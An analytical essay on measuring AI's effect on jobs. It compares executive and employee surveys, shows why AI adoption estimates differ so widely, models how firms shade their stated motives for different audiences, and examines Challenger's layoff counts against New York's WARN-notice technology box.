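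As with the CFO Survey's forecasting record, none of this tests whether executives know how much of the change is due to AI. For any firm,

employment growth = effect of AI + effect of everything else.

Suppose an executive expects employment to grow by 2%, with new orders adding 3% and AI subtracting 1%. A year later, employment has grown by 2%. The forecast of the total was correct, but the total would be the same if orders had added 6% and AI had subtracted 4%, or if AI had had no effect and orders had added 2%.

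The expected AI effect is also small compared with the usual changes in headcount. Firms' forecasts of employment growth in the charts run from about −40% to +40%, while US executives expected AI to change employment by an average of −1.2% over three years, or about one person in a firm of 100. Executives could get the AI part completely wrong without making the panel's record on headcount noticeably worse. The check also covers only forecasts one year ahead, from a decade when generative AI was mostly absent.

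Executives may not cleanly separate AI's effect on employment from other causes. UK firms that expected employment to grow ten percentage points faster in 2025 also expected AI's effect on employment to be about half a point less negative. Some link is inevitable, because any AI effect is part of total growth. But executives at shrinking firms may also blame AI for job losses that have other causes, and the regression can't separate these two explanations.

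### Executives and employees disagree

In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues asked roughly 3,000 working Americans the same questions about jobs and productivity, through a regular survey of US residents aged 20 to 64.

| Effect of AI on the respondent's firm | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, past three years | −0.09% | +0.33% |
| Employment, next three years | −1.19% | +0.45% |
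| Sales per employee, next three years | +2.25% | +0.92% |
| Output, next three years (sum of the two rows above) | +1.06% | +1.37% |

Executives and employees both expect AI to raise output by a little over 1%, but executives expect fewer people to produce it and employees expect more.

Executives probably know more about future headcount, since they make the plans and staff tend to hear about them late. Employees may also be hopeful, because few people like to predict that their own workplace will shrink. The executives' advantage is less obvious on productivity. A worker who uses a tool every day sees more of its mistakes than the executive who approved it, and workers expected less than half the gain that executives did.

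The employees did not work for the executives' firms, so the researchers can't tell whether the two groups' answers differ because they see the same conditions differently or because their workplaces differ. The researchers adjusted the employee sample to match the population by age, sex, education and earnings, but not by size of employer, even though executives' forecasts vary a lot with firm size. Asking a finance chief and a few line managers at the same firm would be a better test.

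### How much AI the executives use

Respondents also reported how much they themselves used AI in a typical working week. Across the four countries, 28% did not use it, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five hours. The average was about 1.5 hours.

Yotzov and colleagues consider executives' own use of AI a helpful measure of adoption, because senior people can tell their subordinates to use AI where they see an opportunity, and because people report their own habits more accurately than their whole firm's. But use varies by role: in the UK panel, 15% of chief executives used AI for more than five hours a week, compared with 3% of finance chiefs, who supply most of the answers. Someone who uses a chatbot for an hour a week may learn how well it summarises a report, but they learn less about software that answers customers' calls, where jobs may be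 at stake.

Exposure to AI may still influence forecasts. UK executives' average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week between early 2025 and the following winter, while the three-year fall in employment they expected from AI grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. The tools also improved and press coverage increased, so this doesn't show that using AI changed their forecasts. Allowing for the other factors, firms whose directors were ten years older on average expected productivity gains and job losses that were each about 0.2 points smaller. The older boards may be underestimating AI, or their firms may actually change less.

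Much of the AI use by employees below executive level may go unrecorded. A poll of workers by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) found that three in ten use AI every day at work, and that most companies have no official policy on it. A finance chief can count the licences the firm pays for, but not a clerk's use of a free chatbot, because it produces no invoice.

### Do firms even use AI?

The estimates of AI adoption that Yotzov and colleagues collected range from 3% of US firms in 2019 to the 88% of organisations that the consultancy McKinsey reported in 2025, although whether a firm uses AI ought to be an easier question than what AI has done to its workforce. Part of that range is due to growth in adoption, but estimates made at nearly the same time also differ widely. The Census Bureau's survey put US adoption at 18% in December 2025, a month after the Atlanta Fed's panel put it at 78%. In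 the UK, Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, gives 23% from the official business survey and 71% from the Decision Maker Panel.

Weighting explains some of the gap. The Atlanta Fed result weights each firm by its number of employees, and large firms use AI more. When the Census Bureau's researchers weighted their February 2024 figure the same way, it rose from 5% to 9%. The same proportional increase would take 18% to about 32%, still less than half of 78%.

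The questions differ too. Yotzov and colleagues showed respondents a list of technologies, including text generation, image processing and robotics, and counted a firm as a user if it ticked any of them. A list reminds people of technologies they would not think of if asked about "AI" in general. In a June 2026 presentation, Yotzov and colleagues give the question, the date, the choice of firms and the choice of person within the firm as reasons for the spread, but do not estimate how much each contributes.

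The share of firms that use AI matters for judging its effect on jobs. About 11% of US firms in the Atlanta Fed panel reported that AI had changed their employment. If 78% of firms use AI, that is one in seven of those users. If only 18% did, it would be more than half, and AI would look much more disruptive.

### Telling ignorance from optimism

William Starbuck and John Mezias reviewed research on the accuracy of managers' perceptions in *Opening Pandora's Box* (1996). They found surprisingly few studies that had compared what managers believed with independent measures, and the evidence they did find suggested that managers often make large errors, even about their own organisations. For a survey on AI the kind of error matters as much as the size. We can write an executive's answer as

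answer = true effect + *b* + *e*,

where *b* is an error that executives share, such as excessive faith in AI, and *e* is an individual mistake that could go either way. Averaging many answers shrinks *e* and leaves *b* untouched. The forecasts of AI's effect on employment have a standard deviation of roughly 2.6 points, so with 6,000 respondents the standard error of the average is only about 0.03 points. That narrow margin is good protection against scattered ignorance and none against shared optimism.

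Respondents who don't know whether AI has affected headcount will probably tick "no impact", which pulls the average towards zero. The nine in ten who reported no effect must include some who looked and found nothing, and others who had no way of knowing.

Comparing forecasts with later reports can reveal optimism. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents to its 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% of respondents in 2026 reported a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Even so, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year.

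Respondents to both McKinsey's and the central banks' surveys seem to overestimate how fast AI will replace staff, but the samples differ. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey's 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, across all functions and levels of seniority, and the two years' respondents are not necessarily from the same firms. A software manager may well forecast cuts without knowing the staffing plan, and a year later may not know whether any took place. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents to the same survey said AI had improved their own productivity, which people at any level can judge more easily than the effect on their employer's total headcount.

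A better test would follow the same panels over time. Yotzov and colleagues planned a second wave for May to July 2026, adding Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November, included newer UK figures. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary by a technology adviser, quotes the Decision Maker Panel's estimate that AI had raised productivity by around 0.5% over three years, up from 0.29% in the first wave. Firms now expected a further 0.9 percentage points a year, up from the roughly 0.6 implied by the first wave's forecast of 1.86% over three years.

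If the new answers date from the summer, the reported gain grew by about 0.2 points in half a year. The earlier forecast implied 0.3, so the executives may have been only slightly too optimistic about productivity. This comparison is rough because the figures are rounded and both come from executives' own judgement.

Firms in the first wave expected a 1.4% fall in employment, which implied a loss of about 0.2 points in half a year, but Heaton reports that the panel still put AI's effect on employment close to zero. With an effect this small, half a year is too short to say that the forecast was wrong. The Bank's Agents, who visit businesses around the country, have heard that AI is making firms less likely to hire or to replace people who leave. A finance chief comparing this year's payroll with last year's could easily miss that, since a post the firm never advertised doesn't appear in either.

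## Why an employer might shade the answer

A finance chief may know that the firm bought an AI tool to avoid replacing six clerks and still put "efficiency" on the form. If she picks that word because of how readers will react, she is answering strategically. Social desirability bias can also shade an answer when nothing material is at stake. A manager may tick "helping our staff" on an anonymous form because it is a nicer thing to have done. A promise of confidentiality reduces strategic answering more than it reduces this wish to look good.

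### An illustrative model

A small model illustrates how far, and in which direction, an employer might shade an answer for each audience. Its numbers are invented, so the results are not estimates.

Let *m* be the true weight of labour saving among a firm's reasons for adopting AI, from 0 (it played no part) to 1 (it was the only reason), and let *r* be the weight the firm reports. The firm gains *g* from its audience for each unit of *r*, or loses if *g* is negative. It also loses (*c*/2)(*r* − *m*)² by distorting the truth, where *c* reflects the risk of exposure and the manager's discomfort at misleading people. Because this loss rises with the square of the distortion, it is very small for slight distortions but grows quickly as they get larger.

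The firm chooses *r* to make *gr* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *m*)² as large as possible. Raising *r* slightly brings in *g* and costs *c*(*r* − *m*), so the firm stops where the two are equal:

*r* = *m* + *g*/*c*.

Suppose *m* = 0.40 and *c* = 1. Investors like the idea of lower wage bills (*g* = +0.2), so the manager tells them 0.60. A regulator might respond to job losses with new rules (*g* = −0.3), so the manager tells the regulator 0.10. The staff of a confidential panel can do little to the firm, but the manager still prefers to look kind (*g* = −0.05) and tells them 0.35.

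The difference between any two reports is the difference in *g* divided by *c*. The true motive cancels out. An outsider who collects all three reports therefore knows that the firm has misled somebody, but can't tell whom. The same reports fit very different firms:

| Audience | Report | *g* if *m* is 0.40 | *g* if *m* is 0.60 | *g* if *m* is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.50 |
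| Confidential panel | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Regulator | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0 |

Averaging the three reports doesn't solve the problem, since their mean is 0.35. Matching answers to different audiences don't prove honesty either, because a firm that expects the same reaction everywhere will shade every answer equally. A gap between answers proves distortion only if the speakers were answering the same question with the same knowledge. Otherwise, one of them may just not have known the answer.

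Knowing the direction of each pressure helps. If investors reward talk of labour saving and regulators punish it, the true figure must lie between 0.10 and 0.60. That range is wide, and the upper limit holds only if investors do push the answer up.

### Workers, customers and politicians

Employees have the most obvious reason to object if a company adopts AI to save labour, and executives need their cooperation. Ma, who studies business technology at the University of Pittsburgh, analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a site where people rate their employers. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and the harshest concerned job security. Sentiment about AI fell sharply when companies announced layoffs due to AI. Firms whose staff felt better about AI were also more productive, which Ma takes as a sign that negative sentiment lowers productivity. Productivity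 could instead affect sentiment, since staff at a thriving firm have less to fear. But an executive who believes Ma's interpretation has a good reason to say the company adopted AI to help people.

Many laid-off workers suspect that they have not heard the whole story. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 Americans who had lost jobs in layoffs within the past two years. In the poll, 22% said their employer had confirmed that AI contributed, and another 31% only suspected it. Resume Genius ran the poll through Pollfish, an online survey firm, on a single day in July, according to its *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026). The suspicions are weak evidence about the cause of the layoffs, because the news gives people plenty of reason to suspect AI. But if employers routinely told workers that AI was a reason for their layoffs, presumably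 more than 22% would have heard it.

Unions can turn an employer's words into a bargaining issue. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike was partly about AI, and the contract that ended it limits how studios may use AI in scriptwriting.

*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, which carries a New York Times report, describes internal Amazon documents whose writers considered avoiding the words "automation" and "A.I." when discussing robots. They suggested "advanced technology" instead, or "cobot", which implies a robot that collaborates with people. According to TechSpot, the company expected a backlash over jobs, and executives considered joining community projects. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one group's view. It also denied that it requires executives to avoid certain terms, and said that its community work is unrelated to automation.

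Fox and Shorey (2025), in *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, cite the documents as an example of presenting replacement as collaboration. They write that Amazon "deliberately sought to avoid" the terms, a stronger claim than the Times' report that people contemplated doing so. Still, the plans were about saving labour. Automation could let Amazon avoid hiring as many as 600,000 people, but because the company expected to sell about twice as many products by 2033, an executive could truthfully call this a plan for growth.

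A company can also soften its account to reassure customers. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) describes how Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, talked up AI's ability to replace workers. Months later he ended an AI-driven hiring freeze and said it was critical for customers to know that "there will always be a human if you want". Klarna may have needed the extra staff, but he explained the decision in terms of the brand.

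It is harder to tell which way political pressure shades the answer. A company that expects lawmakers to act on AI job losses has a reason to keep quiet about its own. But Peter Cohan of Babson College, interviewed in *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026), points out that a company blaming layoffs on tariffs risks an attack from the Trump administration. Blaming AI is safer than blaming tariffs.

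Rumage reports that none of 160 companies filing layoff notices in New York ticked the state's new box for automation, although some of them, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had linked AI to efficiency elsewhere. This resembles the gap in the model between what a company tells investors and what it tells the regulator. The difference could also be innocent, because a chief executive on an earnings call describes the company's direction, while the form concerns one particular layoff.

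Many bosses are evidently willing to say they want AI to cut jobs, even though these audiences may object. CIO Dive reports that nearly a third of chief executives surveyed by Businessolver, which sells an employee-benefits platform, called trimming headcount their key objective for AI. That is a higher share than in the PYMNTS poll of finance chiefs, where at most 23% could have named cost-cutting. However, the two surveys differ in wording and sample, and Businessolver has a commercial interest in persuading employers to look after their staff.

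### What investors reward

Executives have an obvious reason to believe that investors prefer AI to other explanations for layoffs, because blaming AI makes a company look modern, without the admission of trouble that comes with blaming falling sales. Cohan calls AI "the least bad reason companies can use". Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspects that some companies "dress up layoffs as a good news story" to hide mistakes such as overhiring, according to Allwork.Space (2026).

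The share-price evidence gives less support to this strategy. Goldman Sachs analysts linked recent layoff announcements to companies' earnings reports and share prices. Clifford reports that the increase in announcements came mainly from companies giving benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation, and that their shares fell by 2% on average. Investors had tended to welcome such restructuring in the past.

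The analysts think investors don't believe the reasons companies give for layoffs. Capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the companies announcing layoffs than at others in their industries, and profits had grown more slowly. A company in that position might need to cut its wage bill whether or not its software could do the work.

Ma's study of five years of AI-related layoff announcements by US public companies found an average share-price reaction close to zero. The reaction was negative or near zero for more than half of the announcements, though a few companies did well, including Block, a financial technology firm whose shares jumped.

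*Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (Briefs, 2026) reports a CNBC count that looks worse. Of 23 large US companies that tied layoffs to AI, 13 were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May 2026, and those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average. This is weak evidence that investors punish AI layoffs. If each share price had been as likely to rise as to fall, 13 or more of the 23 would have fallen about a third of the time. The comparison also covers a different period for each company and doesn't adjust for the rest of the market. Briefs' examples include Fiverr, which isn't in the S&P 500, so Briefs may have made a mistake in reporting CNBC's count.

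The reward for naming AI, *g*, is the difference between the share price after that explanation and the price after another one. None of these figures measures it directly, because investors hear only one explanation. If a company's shares would have dropped 5% on news of weak demand but dropped 2% on news of automation, blaming AI was worth three percentage points even though the price fell. Goldman's results are compatible with this, because shares of companies that cited restructuring fell further.

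Executives also act on the reaction they expect. Clifford describes boasting about layoffs and AI as something of a trend among chief executives in late 2025, especially in technology, and quotes a Fortune colleague's view that a smaller workforce was becoming "a badge of honor". A chief executive who believes this may exaggerate AI's role for years before learning from the share price that investors disagree. It is therefore reasonable to expect statements to investors to lean towards AI, but they are not a safe upper limit on the labour-saving motive, because some executives will have noticed the poor reactions and toned down their claims.

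### The legal cost of misleading investors

In the model, legal risk raises *c*, the cost of distortion. Doubling *c* to 2 would move both reports closer to the truth, cutting the report to investors from 0.60 to 0.50 and raising the report to the regulator from 0.10 to 0.25.

David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, warns that companies "can face serious repercussions" if financial regulators think they have misled shareholders about the reasons for layoffs (Bracewell, 2026). He adds that employees usually know how much AI their employer uses. If a company blames AI for layoffs and the staff have never seen it used in their work, they will stop trusting management. Some could presumably tell a journalist or a regulator.

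In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay $400,000 between them over misleading statements about their use of AI. But those statements were about the firms' own services. It is much easier to show that a company lacks the AI it advertises than to show that AI was not the reason for a job cut, especially if the company did have some AI and had several reasons for the cut.

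Forecasts also carry less legal risk than claims about what has already happened. A 1995 US law gives companies some protection from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they add meaningful warnings. It is therefore safer to say "AI will let us run with fewer people" than "AI has replaced these 4,000 people". A company that wants to impress investors at low risk will talk about the future, and those statements are hard to check against its records.

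### The Resume.org poll

The best-known evidence that employers exaggerate AI's role is a poll publicised by Resume.org, a company that helps people write CVs. Its press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026), reports that 59% of 1,000 US hiring managers surveyed in December 2025 said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints.

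Most of that 59% agreed only in part. Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026), a post on the same poll, splits it into 17% who do this "exactly" and 42% who do it "somewhat". Those labels suggest that Resume.org gave respondents a description and asked how well it fitted their company. People tend to agree with statements they are shown, and this one combines two claims, that the company stresses AI and that it does so to please an audience. A manager whose company mentions AI for good reasons might still answer "somewhat".

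The poll's published totals don't show how many of the companies that stressed AI had seen little or no effect from it on staffing. In the same survey, 9% said AI had fully replaced some roles, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and another 45% reported little or no effect on staffing. The share that stressed AI despite reporting little or no effect could be anywhere from about 5% of the sample, if everyone in the first two groups stressed AI, to 45%, if everyone in the third group did.

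The release gives no sampling method, no breakdown by company size and no explanation of how Resume.org checked that respondents were hiring managers, so impostors are a concern here too. Even real hiring managers may not have written their company's announcements.

HRTechEdge's *Resume.org Survey Finds 2026 Layoffs Loom as AI Reshapes the Workforce* describes an earlier poll by the same company, from September 2025, in which 55% of organisations planning layoffs cited economic conditions, well ahead of AI. By December, AI was the leading reason, at 44%, and budget constraints came third. The shift may be due more to changes in the list of options than to changes in the economy over those three months.

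The poll is reasonable evidence that some companies knowingly play up AI. It can't tell us that most do.

### Asking indirectly

Respondents have less reason to shade an answer when they expect no consequences from it. Survey researchers have therefore designed questions that hide each person's answer, even from the researcher, but still produce an estimate for the group.

The most widely used method for asking about sensitive motives is the list experiment. A researcher splits firms at random into two groups and shows the first group four ordinary reasons for adopting AI, such as faster work, fewer mistakes, better customer service and keeping up with competitors. The second group sees the same four reasons plus a sensitive one, needing fewer staff. Respondents report only how many reasons apply, so a manager who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether needing fewer staff is one of them.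 If the first group averages 2.10 and the second 2.45, the sensitive reason must account for the difference of 0.35, which means about 35% of firms hold it.

The calculation works only if respondents report the count honestly and the extra item doesn't change their answers about the other four. Respondents also lose their secrecy if they answer "zero" or "five". A manager who answers "five" has disclosed that every reason applies, so researchers choose ordinary reasons that seldom all apply to the same firm.

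Secrecy also makes the estimate much less precise. With 350 firms in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/350 + 1/350), or about 0.076. The 95% margin is about 15 points either way, so with an estimate of 35%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. A direct question to the same 700 firms would have a margin of under four points. In the 451 Research survey, 24% of firms chose headcount reduction. If the same share admitted the motive when asked directly, researchers could not tell from a list experiment of this size whether the other 11 points were concealment or chance. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 6,100 firms, slightly more than the four-country executive panels have in total.

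The method also estimates how common a motive is in a group without identifying which firms hold it, so a researcher could not link each firm's hidden motive to its payroll. The researcher could instead compare the estimates for firms that later shrank and firms that did not, but splitting the sample in half would widen each margin of error to about 21 points.

Edmund Malesky, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Nathan Jensen used a list experiment in *Monopoly Money* (2015) to study bribery in surveys of about 20,000 firms in Vietnam, where admitting it directly could be dangerous. The main surveys of employers' AI motives, including the CFO Survey, ask directly. Their organisers could add a list experiment without changing much else, though with 734 respondents the CFO Survey would have roughly the margin above.

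A randomised-response question uses chance to protect the people answering it. Each manager privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Among 1,000 managers, about 500 say "yes" because of the coin. If the total is 675, the other 175 came from the 500 who answered truthfully, which again implies 35%. Nobody can tell why any particular manager said "yes". But respondents must understand and trust the procedure, and a busy finance chief may find it silly.

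A simpler approach is to ask about other people. Scharf of Wells Fargo did something like this when he spoke for other bank chiefs. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas (2025) compared what university students said about their own AI use with what they said about their peers', and found that the students reported considerably more use by their peers. They attributed the gap to social desirability bias, though some of it could come from students overestimating their peers' use.

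Employees who worry about seeming lazy or replaceable also have a reason to hide their AI use from a manager. When they do, the manager sees faster work and credits the employee. A survey of executives would then understate AI's contribution to productivity even if every executive answered honestly.

### An experiment with German managers

Researchers can also ask directly but vary the situation the question describes. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) did this with managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and professional services. They added the experiment to a quarterly survey that the ZEW research institute in Mannheim sends by post to chief executives. About 12% of the 11,748 firms contacted ended up in the sample. In an earlier wave, 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members.

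The managers imagined that their company needed extra long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. A randomly chosen 730 of them read about standardised tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research, while the other 705 read about tasks requiring judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. All then rated how likely their company would be to use AI "instead of hiring an additional entry-level employee", from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

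Managers' average willingness to use AI in place of a recruit was 3.2 for standardised tasks, slightly above the midpoint. It was about half a point lower for complex tasks (0.54 after allowing for differences between firms). Managers who often used AI themselves were more willing. Difficulty in recruiting made no reliable difference, so a shortage of applicants, though a respectable reason for buying AI, does not seem to explain much of the willingness.

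Under the reporting model, the half-point difference between the groups seems more trustworthy than the 3.2. If managers understate their willingness to replace juniors, the 3.2 is too low, but the difference is unaffected if they understate it equally in both groups. No manager saw both descriptions, so none could adjust one answer to look consistent with the other. Some of the difference would reflect embarrassment, however, if managers felt more ashamed of replacing a junior who exercises judgement than one who tidies data.

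Shading may matter more for a second question, on how important it is for a human to review AI's output. Even for standardised tasks, the average rating was 4.3 out of 5, and complexity raised it by only 0.15. Few managers would want to say that nobody checks the work, so high scores may be weak evidence of what firms do.

Rost and Stephany had planned to ask managers, before presenting the scenario, how important entry-level employees were to the firm's future supply of talent. They moved the question after the scenario because they were concerned that it would make managers think about the long-term consequences and change their answers about AI.

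Before the scenario, the managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany predicted that managers would expect to increase hiring of experienced people to work alongside AI, but on average managers expected to hire fewer of them too. These figures are shares of firms, not of jobs, and all the answers are about intentions. A real decision would also depend on wages, the cost of the software and who applied.

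Among firms whose revenue had fallen in the past quarter and that expected another fall, 41.9% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with mixed or steady revenue. Struggling firms may really turn to AI to save on wages, or their managers may credit AI with a hiring freeze that weak sales would have caused anyway, as the executives of shrinking UK firms may have done. The managers surveyed had little to gain from impressing a research institute, so if they were misattributing the freeze, they may have believed the explanation themselves. Rost and Stephany did not plan this comparison in advance, and only 129 of the firms that answered the entry-level question were in sustained decline.

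## Layoffs: the reasons given and whether they hold up

Layoffs allow the most direct comparison of what employers tell different audiences, because a company that dismisses several hundred people usually has to explain why to staff, investors, journalists and a labour department within a few weeks. In the best-known public count, US employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI between January and November 2026. But the best-known official count comes from New York, which has asked employers since March 2025 whether technology contributed to the layoffs they report, and none of the more than 160 companies that filed in about a year said yes.

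### How Challenger counts

The public figure for job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which helps laid-off employees find new work. Every month it counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by industry, state and the reason given. It has listed AI as a reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that AI was the reason given for 20,992 job cuts in November, 28% of that month's total, and for 21% of the cuts announced so far in 2026.

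Challenger, Gray & Christmas appears to assign each job cut exactly one reason, since the 28 reasons listed in its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) add up to the year's total of 1,206,374 cuts. But companies often give several reasons for a layoff. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble named AI among the reasons for a large planned reduction, and the insurer Allstate called it a factor in its cuts. In such cases, Challenger has to divide the jobs among the reasons or assign them all to one. If it assigns them all to AI, the AI count will include jobs that would have been cut anyway.

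Challenger's categories can also hide AI's role. Employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025, but Challenger listed another 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Including them would raise AI's share of the year's cuts from 4.5% to 6.2%. Employers gave no reason for 21,918 cuts and cited restructuring for 133,611, a broad label that could include cuts related to AI.

Challenger counts job cuts when a company announces them, however long the company takes to make them. Blumenfeld (2026) notes in the firm's November *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had 15,790 announced cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger records cuts at a company's headquarters if the announcement gives no other location, so most of the 15,790 probably belong to this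 plan. If Challenger coded the whole plan as AI, the plan could account for up to three-quarters of November's AI total.

A few large announcements would also explain why the series fluctuates so much. IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026) gives the totals up to May, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) adds June, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) adds July. Subtracting each running total from the next gives the following figures.

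| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–April | 49,135 | 12,284 |
| May | 38,579 | 38,579 |
| June | 14,029 | 14,029 |
| July | 10,970 | 10,970 |
| August–September | 7,423 | 3,712 |
| October | 1,265 | 1,265 |
| November | 20,992 | 20,992 |

The monthly count of layoffs attributed to AI fell 97% between May and October, then recovered much of that drop in November. These swings mostly reflect when big employers chose to announce their plans, rather than equally large changes in AI's ability to replace workers.

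AI's share of announced cuts rose from under 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21%, partly because the total fell. AI-attributed cuts rose by 160%, while all announced cuts fell by 41%, largely because the federal government had made very large cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would be about 12%.

Announced cuts are also a small part of all job losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, reports an Oxford Economics estimate that 1.5 to 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs each month, or 16.5 to 19.8 million over eleven months. Challenger's whole count is about 4% of that total, and the cuts attributed to AI are less than 1% of it.

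### New York's question

In January 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state's labour department to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices. Since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and the department asks any employer that ticks it to name the technology. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that employers instead gave reasons such as economic conditions, bankruptcy, lost contracts, a sale of the business or relocation.

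Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports a sample, after nearly a year, of 162 employers, more than 750 notices and nearly 28,300 workers. According to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026), the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

The result has not visibly changed since. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) reported in Newsweek on 3 December that no notice had cited AI, but her figure again covers only the first year and so leaves out the period when employers blamed AI most. Based on the monthly shares IANS reports, roughly 130,000 of Challenger's 142,393 cuts date from March 2026 or later, so the 2026 total and New York's zero cover mostly different periods.

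An unticked box is also hard to interpret, because an employer that considered the question and decided the answer was no submits the same form as one that skipped it. Lawyers disagree on whether employers have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) describe the box as mandatory. The National Law Review article notes that legislators never amended the statute to mention the box, so employers may wonder whether it is optional, which technologies count, and whether AI must be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state gives clearer guidance.

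When Hochul announced the plan, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that employers' reluctance to admit AI's role in layoffs was an obstacle to the plan's success.

### What zero out of 160 rules out

Suppose that technology contributed to layoffs at a share *p* of the companies that file notices, and that every one of those companies ticks the box. The chance that none of 160 companies ticks it is

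(1 − *p*)¹⁶⁰.

The chance of getting no ticks falls to 5% when the true share, *p*, is about 1.9%, and it is lower for any larger share, so 1.9% is the usual 95% upper limit. As a shortcut, the limit for zero cases in *n* observations is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/160, or 1.9%.

But some affected companies may leave the box empty. If only a share *h* of them tick it, the 1.9% limit applies to *h* × *p*, the chance that any given company ticks the box, so the limit on *p* is 1.9% divided by *h*.

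| Share of affected companies that tick the box | Highest plausible share of companies with technology-related layoffs |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9% |
| Half | 3.7% |
| One in four | 7.4% |
| One in ten | 19% |
| One in twenty | 37% |

If fewer than about one in 54 affected companies tick the box, the limit reaches 100%, and a count of zero would be unsurprising even if technology had contributed to every layoff in the state. Nobody seems to have measured this share, *h*, so New York's result supports a low rate of AI layoffs only if one already trusts companies to fill in the forms accurately.

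The sample size should be the 160 companies, not the 750 notices, because a company's legal department probably answers the question the same way each time. Using 750 would give a limit of 0.4% and make the result seem far more certain than it is.

According to Challenger, employers attributed 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. If the same percentage of New York's 160 filers had AI-related layoffs, about seven should have ticked the box, but none did. The chance of that would be less than one in a thousand if all the filers with AI-related layoffs answered truthfully, and about a half if only one in ten did.

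That comparison assumes that a share of jobs is also a share of companies. The two may differ, because a few very large employers can account for most of the jobs attributed to AI. One company is only 0.6% of New York's filers, whether it lays off 30 people or 3,000. So 4.5% of jobs could be consistent with well under 1.9% of companies, and both counts could then be right even if the companies answered honestly.

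### How both counts could be honest

Part of the gap exists because some layoffs don't require a notice. According to SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, New York's rules apply to employers with at least 50 full-time staff. They must file if they lay off 250 people, or at least 25 who make up a third of the workforce at one location. A company that dismisses 200 of the 1,000 people in a Manhattan office meets neither test, but Challenger would still count those cuts if the company announced them in a press release. Challenger lists 109,030 cuts for New York in 2025, nearly four times as many as the notices covered over a similar period. Some of those jobs were probably in other states, at companies headquartered in New York.

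New York employers generally have to give notice 90 days before a layoff, but companies can announce job cuts years ahead. The computer maker HP expects its AI plans to lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts by 2028, according to Rumage. Plans like these will lead to notices only when particular layoffs approach, and some plans never lead to layoffs. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to please investors and did not carry out.

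Cappelli also found that in layoff announcements that headlines attribute to AI, companies use the future tense: "We expect that AI will cover this work." An executive could say that to investors and still honestly leave New York's box empty, because no software has replaced anyone yet.

It is not always clear whether an employer should say that technology contributed to a layoff. Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* reports that HubSpot, a software company, laid off about 660 people and said that AI-related efficiencies were not the cause, but its chief executive also said that an AI-focused strategy meant the company had to "move faster". The answer is equally unclear if an employer cuts staff to pay for AI, or because customers now use a chatbot instead of its product.

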